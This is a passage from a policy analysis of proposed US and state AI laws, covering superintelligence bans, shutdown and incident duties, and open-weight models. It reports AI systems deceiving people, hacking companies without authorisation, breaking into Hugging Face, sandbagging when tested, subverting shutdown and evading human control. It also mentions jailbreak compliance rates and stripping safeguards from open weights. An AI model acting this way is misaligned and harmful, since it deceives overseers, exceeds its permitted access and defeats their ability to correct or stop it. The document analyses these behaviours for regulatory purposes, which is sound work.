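S. 5493 also bans superintelligence itself, and the sponsors changed their definition in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar included any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The introduced bill, as Stan describes it, covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover systems that could disempower humanity, and the summary's definition of disempowerment included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

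AI that equals human reasoning is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day of the summary, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If it did qualify, the first definition would have outlawed a commercial product on its launch day. Under the introduced wording, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra beats people in most domains. The September 3 press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office already referred to systems that surpass human intelligence, so "match" may have been loose drafting rather than a policy the sponsors later abandoned.

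"Most domains" is hard to apply because there is no agreed list of domains to count. A model might do better than people in most university subjects but worse in most occupations. The result also depends on whether the model is compared with an average adult or with the best expert in each field. Yet the bill needs some such qualifier. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) shortens the definition to AI that exceeds human capabilities, which could cover chess programs that have outplayed people for decades.

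Critics of the ban have responded to different documents. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation published its objection on September 3, when only the summary was available. It said the ban would hold back medicine and science, an objection that applies to the pause as much as to the definition and so still applies after the change of wording. Reason's November 19 article addresses the introduced text. Its argument is based mainly on the precursor list, which a narrower definition of superintelligence does not fix.

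The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 2938, also uses the word "match" but adds conditions. It defines superintelligence as AI that does at least as well as people in most cognitive domains, can work unsupervised for long stretches in open-ended settings, and might be able to alter itself to escape human control. A chatbot that outscored people in every exam but did nothing on its own initiative would not meet that definition.

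S. 2938 would not make a system illegal for meeting the definition of superintelligence. Developers' duties depend on the 10^26 threshold, while the Energy Department would assess whether systems might reach superintelligence and prepare options for Congress. The department's plan must also analyse several of the precursor traits (weaponization potential, scheming and automated AI development) in the systems it has tested, but showing these traits would not make a system illegal either. An official who misjudged a trait under S. 2938 would therefore produce a flawed report, whereas the same mistake under S. 5493 could make someone's research project illegal.

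### Whether today's systems already have the traits

Reason mainly argues that AI already in use has the banned traits. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, who said in their press release for the introduced bill that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both statements closely match traits on the bill's list. If they are accurate, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already run.

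The evidence on hacking supports the sponsors. An agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework, in one of its models. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than finding it, but the reported wording of the trait does not require critical-level skill, so a much less capable model might qualify.

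Automated research is harder to judge. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, which is relevant to the phrase "greatly accelerate". Reason grants that people could debate whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly", but argues that "automate" does not need a qualifier like that.

That leaves open how much of the work a system has to automate. If the trait means doing the whole job, from choosing a question to interpreting the result, METR's estimate does not show that any current model has it. The estimate is based on well-specified tasks with clear measures of success, and much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding which tasks are worth specifying. If automating some steps is enough, software has had the trait since the 2010s, when it was already used to tune training settings and search for better network designs.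 Much of that software was written in universities.

General-purpose tools make it even harder to separate AI that automates AI research from AI used in other sciences. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a wider effort to speed up many sciences with AI. An agent that writes and debugs code for a climate model can do the same for a machine-learning experiment.

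All of this evidence concerns closed models. Whether downloadable models share these traits depends on the trait and how strictly it is defined. Of these traits, deception requires the least ability. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, sometimes misled human players about its plans. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, and Meta made the weights available to researchers. Open-weight models can also modify themselves more easily than closed ones, because a user can give an agent access to its own weights and a training script, which a customer of a closed service normally cannot do.

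The best early test of an open-weight model's weapons and hacking abilities was more reassuring. Before releasing gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "high" capability level. But open labs have since released much stronger models. Abilities that appear first in closed models have usually reached open ones within about a year, so if the sponsors are right about today's closed models, open labs will probably face the same problem in 2027.

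Sanders might welcome Reason's conclusion about the leading companies' models, since his bill is meant to stop them. Smaller models are the problem for the sponsors. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a small lab has little reason to rely on that assurance when the list has no cut-offs.

### How an agency would test for a trait

If the new Department of Artificial Intelligence wanted to know whether a model could automate AI research, its officials would have to choose a test, get the model to perform its best, set a cut-off and decide what to do about the result.

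Tests that use research problems with known answers are easy to grade, but they measure only the well-specified part of research. Deception is harder to measure than research ability, because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. Testers can ask a question in a neutral setting, then ask it again where a false answer would help the model reach some goal. A model that answers correctly the first time and falsely the second may be deceiving them, or it may be playing a character, as many users ask models to do.

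A first attempt usually understates what a model can do. Testers get better results when they rewrite the instructions, supply tools, fine-tune the model or allow more attempts. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 64% in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20) and over 99% in 100. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on how many attempts the rules allow. Some models also perform worse when they detect a test, so a low score is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

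S. 2938 would have the government do much of this work. It calls for classified tests, attacks by experts as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors, and methods at least as strong as the jailbreaking techniques (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that officials expect in the real world. Government testers might find an ability that the university group behind a model had no means of finding. Under a ban like S. 5493, the group might learn only then that its model was illegal.

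Officials have to pick the test score at which the ban begins. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. If dangerous models are rare, most of the positive results can be wrong even with a very accurate test.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 out of 1,000 models have the trait. The test catches 90% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't.

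| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Does not have it | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |
| Total | About 59 | About 941 | 1,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged models have the trait. If 500 of the 1,000 models had it, the same test would produce 450 correct flags and 25 false ones. The test would therefore work well on a few frontier models, many of which probably have the trait, but badly on a large population of small models that mostly lack it.

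A second round of testing would help. If the errors were independent, repeating the test on the flagged models would leave about eight correct flags and two or three false ones, but would miss about one more model that has the trait. In practice, the same flaw can cause errors in both rounds, for example when the test answers have leaked into a model's training data.

Testing for six traits increases the risk of banning a harmless model, because under the bill one positive result is enough to trigger a ban. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless model is flagged at least once is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%.

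How much these errors matter depends on what a flag leads to. Fifty false flags would take some staff time if they led only to closer testing, but if they led to prosecution, many universities would avoid projects that come anywhere near the list. People who believe that one missed model could end humanity would accept far more than 50 false alarms, which is reasonable on their premise. Even they would benefit from a more accurate test, because investigators busy with 50 harmless models have less time to find the dangerous one that the test missed.

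### Models that someone could easily modify

The September 3 summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities. That phrase does not appear in press accounts of the definition in the introduced bill, but lawmakers who reintroduce the bill in 2027 could use either version.

The phrase is sensibly meant to stop a company from building a banned system, training it to refuse certain requests and claiming the system is legal, even though a customer could undo that training in an afternoon.

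The developer of a closed model can make a reasonable attempt to comply. Customers can modify the model only through the company's own service, so the company can test the options it offers, monitor their use and withdraw any that cause trouble. But once an open lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools, merge it with another model or run a thousand copies together, so the lab has no such list of options to test.

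If "easily" refers to cost, it describes nearly all fine-tuning. At the computing prices used earlier, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens costs about $67. If the word refers to skill, what counts as easy changes whenever someone releases a tool that automates the work.

Tests can't prove that no successful modification exists. A negative result shows only that the testers failed with the budget and methods they had. Someone may publish a cheaper technique two years later, and a model that was legal when the lab released it would then meet the definition, even though the lab had done nothing further.

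Drafters could make the phrase manageable by limiting it to modifications that cost less than a stated amount and use methods publicly known on the release date. A developer could then try to produce the most dangerous version possible within those limits and report the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B. This would still be demanding for a non-profit such as the Allen Institute, which would need biology and cybersecurity specialists as well as computing time.

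### Why name precursors at all

A simpler law would ban the outcome that people fear. The second part of the definition in S. 5493 does this by covering systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Legally, such a definition fails when it matters most, because a company can sincerely maintain that its system would never do this, and prosecutors have no agreed way to prove beforehand that it could. Since prosecution afterwards would be too late, the law must name something that people can detect earlier.

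Arms control works this way, using criteria that officials can check long before anyone starts a war. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. International inspectors use 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the rough amount from which a state might make a bomb. Many exporting governments apply their strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

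Reason objects that S. 5493 appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Any precursor rule does this, and people who think the harm would be irreversible see that as the reason to have one. A better criticism is that the bill's listed traits are much vaguer than a threshold such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

An early sign that triggers a ban has to be closely tied to the danger. Otherwise, even if the law defines the sign precisely, developers will remove the listed feature and keep the ability that made the system dangerous. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons defined many semi-automatic rifles partly by features such as pistol grips and bayonet mounts, and manufacturers responded with similar rifles without those features.

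Automating AI research comes closest to meeting that standard. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate this work, it will be possible to run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Software can improve without new chip factories, so progress could become much faster than it is today. Whether it would then keep accelerating depends on whether the gains from better automated researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. The outcome is uncertain, but the argument at least explains how this trait could lead to superintelligence, whereas a poker program's ability to bluff has no comparable path to it.

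Supporters of a ban can also defend vague or overbroad terms as a temporary measure. They can argue that nobody knows where the danger begins, and waiting for a precise definition could mean reaching that point first. In their view, Congress should start with a broad rule and narrow it as understanding improves. This is a coherent response to uncertainty, but it works only if someone later narrows the rule. Until then, a frontier company can pay lawyers and testers to establish which projects are safe, while a small lab may drop uncertain projects instead.

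### What a workable definition would need

A usable definition would specify the task, the test conditions and the cut-off. For example, a system might have the research trait if it can complete at least half of a confidential set of AI research projects, working alone and using up to $10,000 of computing per project, where each project would take a skilled person a month. A developer could commission that test and understand the result. The agency would have to replace projects as they leaked and revise the cut-off as methods improved, with enough notice that a university's existing model did not suddenly become illegal.

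A trigger based on weapons design also needs a baseline, because a model that repeats textbook chemistry gives a weapon designer nothing that a library doesn't. Officials should ask how much further a person gets with the model than with books, search engines and existing models.

A bill could define deception more narrowly. S. 2938 defines "scheming behavior" as behavior by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators, which would exclude a poker program bluffing its opponents. A bill could also define self-modification as only those changes that help a system avoid human control, as S. 2938 does in its definition of superintelligence. Research on models that keep learning in use could then mostly continue.

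A minimum size would remove most of the false flags, but it would also sacrifice the main advantage of a capability trigger, its ability to catch small or modified models. Congress could instead use size to decide who has to test and capabilities to decide what is illegal. Developers of models trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations would have to test them before release. Below that level, the ban would take effect only after the department had tested a particular model and notified its developer. The department would need enough staff to find suspicious models among the many that are published, and supporters of the ban could fairly object that thousands of people might already have downloaded the weights by the time a notice arrived.

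## Duties that published weights cannot meet

A company can comply within hours with an official order to withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. A lab that has published the weights can take down its download page and delete its own files, but it can't delete copies held by others. A legal duty that a lab can't meet after release works much like a ban on release, even in a bill with no provisions on open weights.

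Export controls that the Commerce Department imposed in June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's new models for a time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls could work because Anthropic ran the models itself. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the controls would have stopped little more than its own service. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls still work only at certain chokepoints.

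| Duty | Where it appears | Company with a hosted model | Open lab after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend or shut down | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act | Stops its servers and ends access | Stops its own downloads and services |
| Monitor use | AI Kill Switch Act | Reads logs and closes accounts | Watches public derivatives and reads complaints |
| Report incidents | Both of the above | Reports what its logs reveal | Reports what other people tell it |
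| Keep weights secure | FRONTIER Act | Restricts access | Can protect only unreleased models |
| Remove a dangerous capability | Sanders-Casar summary | Replaces the model for every customer | Publishes a new version while the old one circulates |
| Destroy the system | Sanders-Casar summary | Deletes every copy, including backups | Deletes its own copies and asks others to do the same |

### Suspension and shutdown

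The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed suspension power. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the government must justify the order.

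An open lab could easily obey such an order. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so the lab would comply by removing the files and closing any service it ran. That would accomplish little, because people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

It is less clear whether they could do so legally. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts "in concert or participation" with them. Federal injunctions use similar wording, which courts generally read to cover people who help the party under the order but not people who act independently. On that reading, a platform hosting the developer's files would have to take them down, but a professor could keep using her own copy unless she was collaborating with the developer.

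But another clause applies the order to any model made by fine-tuning, pruning or merging the suspended one. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which would include many distilled models. The professor's fine-tuned version therefore seems to fall under the order even though she does not. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones up to ten years in prison, so a cautious university would probably tell her to stop. Drafters could add a sentence confirming that the order does not bind independent holders, though this would also make plain how many copies the order leaves running.

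The rule for lifting an order is also a problem, because the secretary must rescind the order if the suspended activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. An open lab could argue that once thousands of people have the weights, restoring the download page adds almost no danger. If a court agreed, suspensions would be hardest to keep in place for the most widely shared models. The power to suspend is much more useful before release, when an order can stop an open model as effectively as a closed one. That power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and none of the open models in the earlier table reached that level.

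The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mostly avoids these problems because it regulates whoever runs the model. It covers only entities that meet the $500 million revenue threshold and offer the system through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism. A lab that only posts files would almost certainly not be covered. A cloud company that earned that much from renting out the same open model would have to be able to stop the model and cut off users, which it can do. The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

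A shutdown duty can therefore coexist with open weights if it applies to hosts, but it cannot reach copies on private machines. The homeland security secretary would have to revise the bill's definitions every year, considering how developers make weights available, so a future rule could bring open labs under the bill or exclude them more firmly.

### Monitoring, incident reports and security

The kill switch bill would require companies to be able to suspend accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk. Companies that host their models can do this. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Over roughly ten days, Anthropic investigated, closed the accounts and notified affected organisations. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would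 have had no logs to read or accounts to close.

Open labs can report incidents more easily than they can monitor use, because the reporting deadlines don't start until the developer has some knowledge of an incident. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The kill switch bill allows 15 days. An open lab would usually learn of misuse only when a victim or journalist reported it, so the lab could comply fully and still give the government little warning. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by also letting the public submit reports.

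Some of the incident definitions fit open models badly. One covers unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights. Many open-weight licences forbid certain uses, so a lab might have to file a report each time it learned that someone had fine-tuned its model for a forbidden purpose. Another covers "loss of control" of a model, which the bill does not define. In the ordinary sense, a lab gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights. The sponsors are unlikely to want a report on every release, but the penalty for a violation can reach $1 million a day, so the term needs a definition.

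The drafters handled security better. Large developers would have to protect "nonpublic model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer, so deliberate publication would not breach the duty. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model as a service and then published it would need a new transparency report by the time of release. An open lab can meet that duty because it can do all of the work before release.

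### Removal and destruction

The superintelligence ban would impose the harshest duties. In their summary, Sanders and Casar describe an agency that would supervise the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

A company can retrain and test a hosted model, then switch every customer to the new version on the same day. An open lab can publish a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous capability will keep the old one. Methods that train a model to "forget" a subject tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and further training can often bring it back. Suppression may be enough for a hosted model, because the company controls any further training, but it offers much less protection for published weights.

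A duty to destroy a model is even harder to meet once its weights are published. Deleting a closed model mostly means finding every backup and proving to an inspector that none remains, but nobody has a list of the copies of a published model. The introduced bill deals with this by forbidding possession as well as development, as Reason reports, which makes each holder responsible for their own copy. No other approach in these proposals clearly covers independent copies, and enforcing this one would mean searching university servers and private computers.

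A milder rule would require an open lab to stop distributing the model, delete the copies it controls, and notify the hosts and users it knows about. California's legislature settled on a similar rule in 2024.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, prevent serious harm and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill as introduced defined to include all copies and derivative models. Developers of open models objected that no one could promise this after publishing weights. Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty to training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

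Lawmakers also had to decide who would be responsible for a modified model. At first, the original developer remained responsible for derivatives almost without limit. A mid-2024 amendment treated a model as new if someone had fine-tuned it with at least a quarter of the original training compute. The final bill used fixed thresholds instead, so anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would become the developer of a new model. At the computing prices used earlier, that many operations would cost about $42 million, so university fine-tuning would have stayed far below the threshold.

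Below those limits, the bill left responsibility with the original developer, which had to take "reasonable care" to keep its model and the derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. This gave academics who modified models a good deal of protection, but the labs that supplied the models had to consider what others might do with the weights.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticized the bill in *Fortune* in August 2024. She argued that holding developers responsible for other people's misuse would discourage open release, and that universities would suffer most because they depend on open models. She also feared that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might later shut down. Amendments had largely addressed the shutdown concern by then, but her objection to liability still applied, because a lab can't know who will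 fine-tune its model or how.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied in the same magazine that the bill was a measured first step aimed at very expensive models. He had already joined Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig in a letter that called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Supporters thought the duty belonged with the original developer, because only that developer can decide whether to release the weights.

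Much of this dispute is over what reasonable care requires when a stranger can cheaply undo a model's safeguards. Developers can keep releasing large open models if they need only test them and publish honest results, but they might be unable to release a highly capable model openly if they must prevent misuse after any foreseeable modification. SB 1047 would have left that question to the courts, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them and might create a false sense of security.

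California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations to issue transparency and incident reports, and the largest of them to publish safety frameworks. A lab that releases its weights can comply with all of it, because the law has no shutdown duty and its security provisions cover only unreleased weights.

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version also covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the bar on deployment and brought the law close to California's. Neither state exempts open weights, but labs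 do not have to control copies they have given away.

The FRONTIER Act borrows from these laws but handles derivative models less clearly than SB 1047 did. Its count of training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under that wording, a cheap fine-tuning project could inherit the base model's total, as described earlier. A university that fine-tuned an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations could owe transparency and incident reports. The sponsors could avoid this by adopting SB 1047's limits for fine-tuning.

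### Why release is different from a launch

People who want special rules for open weights often argue that developers do not know everything a model can do when they release it, and that users keep extending its abilities afterwards. A host that discovers a danger six months after release can restrict the model. An open lab cannot withdraw weights it has published, so it has to anticipate at release everything people may do with them for years. Even a modest chance of a catastrophic discovery can therefore justify waiting, since the lab can still publish later.

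Safeguards are also weaker once the weights are public. A company can train a hosted model to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate software, and ban customers who keep trying. Someone with the weights can run the model without that software and train away its refusals for far less than the model cost to build. Some open models have weak refusals to begin with. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 2025, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

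Once weights are published, lack of skill is also no longer much of a barrier to misuse. Each person who attacks a hosted model has to get past the company's active defences, and the company can close a gap once it learns of it. With an open model, one capable person can strip out the safeguards and post the result for anyone to download.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) shows why biology worries these critics most. It contains 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a closed model from that spring, scored 43.8%. Open models have since passed o3 on many general tests, so some downloadable models can probably give comparable troubleshooting advice.

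Good advice does not necessarily produce a working virus, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and with so few successes the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of a virologist. It does not establish what late-2026 models do, or how much they help people who already have training.

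### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a lab can't remove a capability after release, it can try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, then a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

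The filtered models scored near chance on proxy questions for biothreat knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning on as many as 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. An attacker had to teach the subject nearly from the beginning instead of restoring knowledge from earlier training.

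This is some of the best evidence that an open lab can meet part of a removal duty before release. It also suggests a workable legal test, in which an official could require a model to resist a stated amount of hostile fine-tuning rather than be impossible to misuse.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models were small, and a more capable one might deduce facts that the filter removed. Filtering would be much harder in cybersecurity, where attackers rely on the same programming knowledge as other programmers. A model without detailed knowledge of virology is also less useful to a vaccine laboratory, which might need a restricted-access version that includes that knowledge.

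Each run in the study took roughly 2.3 × 10^22 operations by the 6ND formula, with about 550 billion tokens per model, and would cost about $32,000. That is far below every threshold in the American bills. The study would still have required approval under the MIRI draft treaty, even though it was designed to make open models safer.

### Risk compared with what already exists

Defenders of open weights answer that a model's dangers should be compared with those of the alternatives. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst would identify a specific threat, measure the risk that exists without the open model, account for current defences and then estimate the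 increase. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on most forms of misuse had skipped some of these steps. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in July 2024, advising the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

OpenAI made such a comparison when it tested gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even the version fine-tuned for dangerous work did worse than o3. Compared with other open-weight models, the fine-tuned version might have raised biological capability slightly, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer, but the method is sound because the testers tried to produce the most dangerous version a user could make.

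The marginal test can miss increases in risk that build up over many releases. Suppose each new open model helps an attacker only 5% more than the last. Every lab can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 20 releases the attacker has about 2.7 times as much help (1.05^20). Regulators would need to compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with its latest competitor. They would also have to consider that a closed model is no longer an alternative once its host cuts off access.

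A one-sided comparison can also leave out the benefits to defenders. A hospital that does not want to send confidential code to an outside company can run an open model on its own machines to look for flaws. Security researchers can keep working with an open model if a host restricts a closed one, as happened in June. However, a model that finds flaws helps defenders only if the owners of the affected systems install repairs before attackers exploit the flaws.

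Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). Keeping weights private evidently did not prevent those break-ins. But OpenAI could stop its agent after discovering the intrusion into Hugging Face. If strangers had been running the same model on their own computers, no single company could have stopped it.

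### The dispute since July 2026

Signers of the July 24 letter on open weights made the defensive argument and also challenged the assumption that closed models are safe. They warned that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", in a passage quoted by Willison. In its reply, Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban on open weights and concentrated on authoritarian governments that might build more powerful models than American companies, and on cyberattacks and biological attacks.

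In *6 months to live for open models*, published before both statements, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who writes about open models, argues that Anthropic's recommendations on distillation would effectively ban nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, hurting the many American companies and developers who build on them. He calls the campaign regulatory capture, meaning the use of regulation to protect an established company. Anthropic does stand to gain from weaker competition, but that has no bearing on whether its safety concerns are correct.

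Lambert's better argument concerns the security of hosted models. He points out that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos while it was still in a small private test, and that users keep finding ways around the safeguards on hosted models. He thinks a company that considers a capability truly dangerous should not offer it through a directly accessible service. This weakens the claim that closed models keep dangerous abilities contained, but a company that notices a problem can still do more about it in a hosted model than in one whose weights it has published.

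On July 12 he predicted that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model. He expected any executive order to begin with Chinese models and government use. He argued that an American ban would achieve little while China allowed the same models, because criminals could still download them. In his view, only a global agreement could limit open models effectively.

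In the first federal decision, by contrast, the White House left American open-weight models out of its framework for voluntary government testing before release, which it gave to leading AI companies at a meeting on August 4 (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Xinhua adds that open models might have to undergo review later if their capabilities jump.

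By mid-October the government had not adopted the limit that Lambert predicted. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no blanket ban. The government had not put Chinese developers of open models on its trade blacklist over distillation, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes restrictions on government purchasing and technical defences by American companies. Lambert's six months end on January 12, 2027, so his forecast could still come true.

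The August exemption spares open labs a delay, but it fits poorly with the argument that releasing weights is irreversible. Officials can test a hosted model after launch and restrict it if they find something alarming, but with an open-weight model they can act on a bad result only in the weeks before publication. A government that accepted this argument would prioritize testing the most capable open models before release and leave the small ones alone.

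## Approval, audits and the cost of compliance

Testing a model before release takes time and money, and the bills would impose that burden in different ways. The superintelligence ban would make developers wait for permission. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put federal officials in charge of testing, while the FRONTIER Act would make the richest companies hire outside examiners. A small lab might easily cope with one of these requirements but not another.

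### A university project under S. 5493

Suppose a consortium of public universities is preparing a successor to the Swiss model Apertus. The training run will take 1.5 × 10^25 operations and cost about $21 million. The project employs 30 people at $200,000 a year each, including overheads.

The consortium would have to stop as soon as the superintelligence ban became law. According to Stan, the pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so the department might never be "fully staffed" in the literal sense. A court would probably accept less than full staffing, but the consortium would have no fixed date to plan around.

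The AI department could take years to write its rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the AI department also took two and a half years, the consortium would have to spend $15 million on salaries to keep its team together. More likely, its grants would run out and the staff would leave. A company would lose time too, but it could move its engineers to products already on sale.

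A president who dislikes the regulator could make the wait longer by leaving its posts empty, as presidents often do with agencies they dislike. Vacancies normally weaken enforcement, but under this bill they would keep the pause in force.

Stan reports that after the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced systems. According to Roll Call, it would also have to file a plan before development and get approval before public release. Research teams often change their data or methods halfway through a run, so it would matter a lot whether each change needed a new review. Reviewers could avoid most of these repeat reviews by approving a range of work, defined for example by a maximum amount of compute and a list of permitted data sources.

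The last approval carries the greatest financial risk because the developer has already paid for the model. A company with several models can absorb one refusal, but the consortium has only one, and a refusal would mean it had spent $21 million on a model it could not release. The consortium would face less risk if the department named the tests and passing scores when it approved the plan.

Two features of drug regulation would help small applicants if an AI bill copied them. A sponsor can start a clinical trial 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency objects, and small companies can get the fee waived on their first application to market a drug. Safety advocates could reasonably object to automatic permission when a mistake might be irreversible, so Congress could limit it to plans below a stated amount of compute.

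Casar defends mandatory approval by arguing that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. People who think the next generation of models could be catastrophic see the delay as the bill's main benefit. That argument is much stronger for a company training at 10^27 operations than for a consortium training at 1.5 × 10^25, but the pause applies equally to both.

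### Testing without a passing score

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy a system trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in the Energy Department's evaluation programme. An open-source release counts as deployment, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki. Participants must hand over what officials request, but the bill sets no score a model must reach, so a developer who cooperated could apparently release a model with alarming results unless Congress stepped in.

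People who want a ban will find this weak, but it suits small developers because they can control whether they comply. Fully open labs would have a further advantage over closed companies, which would have to hand over trade secrets. An open lab publishes its data, code and weights anyway, so it would only have to send them to the government earlier.

Violators would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no reduction for small or non-profit developers. A university that misunderstood a request and took two weeks to correct the mistake would owe at least $14 million, about the price of a 10^25 training run. The FRONTIER Act instead makes $1 million a day the maximum penalty for violating its reporting duties.

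### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

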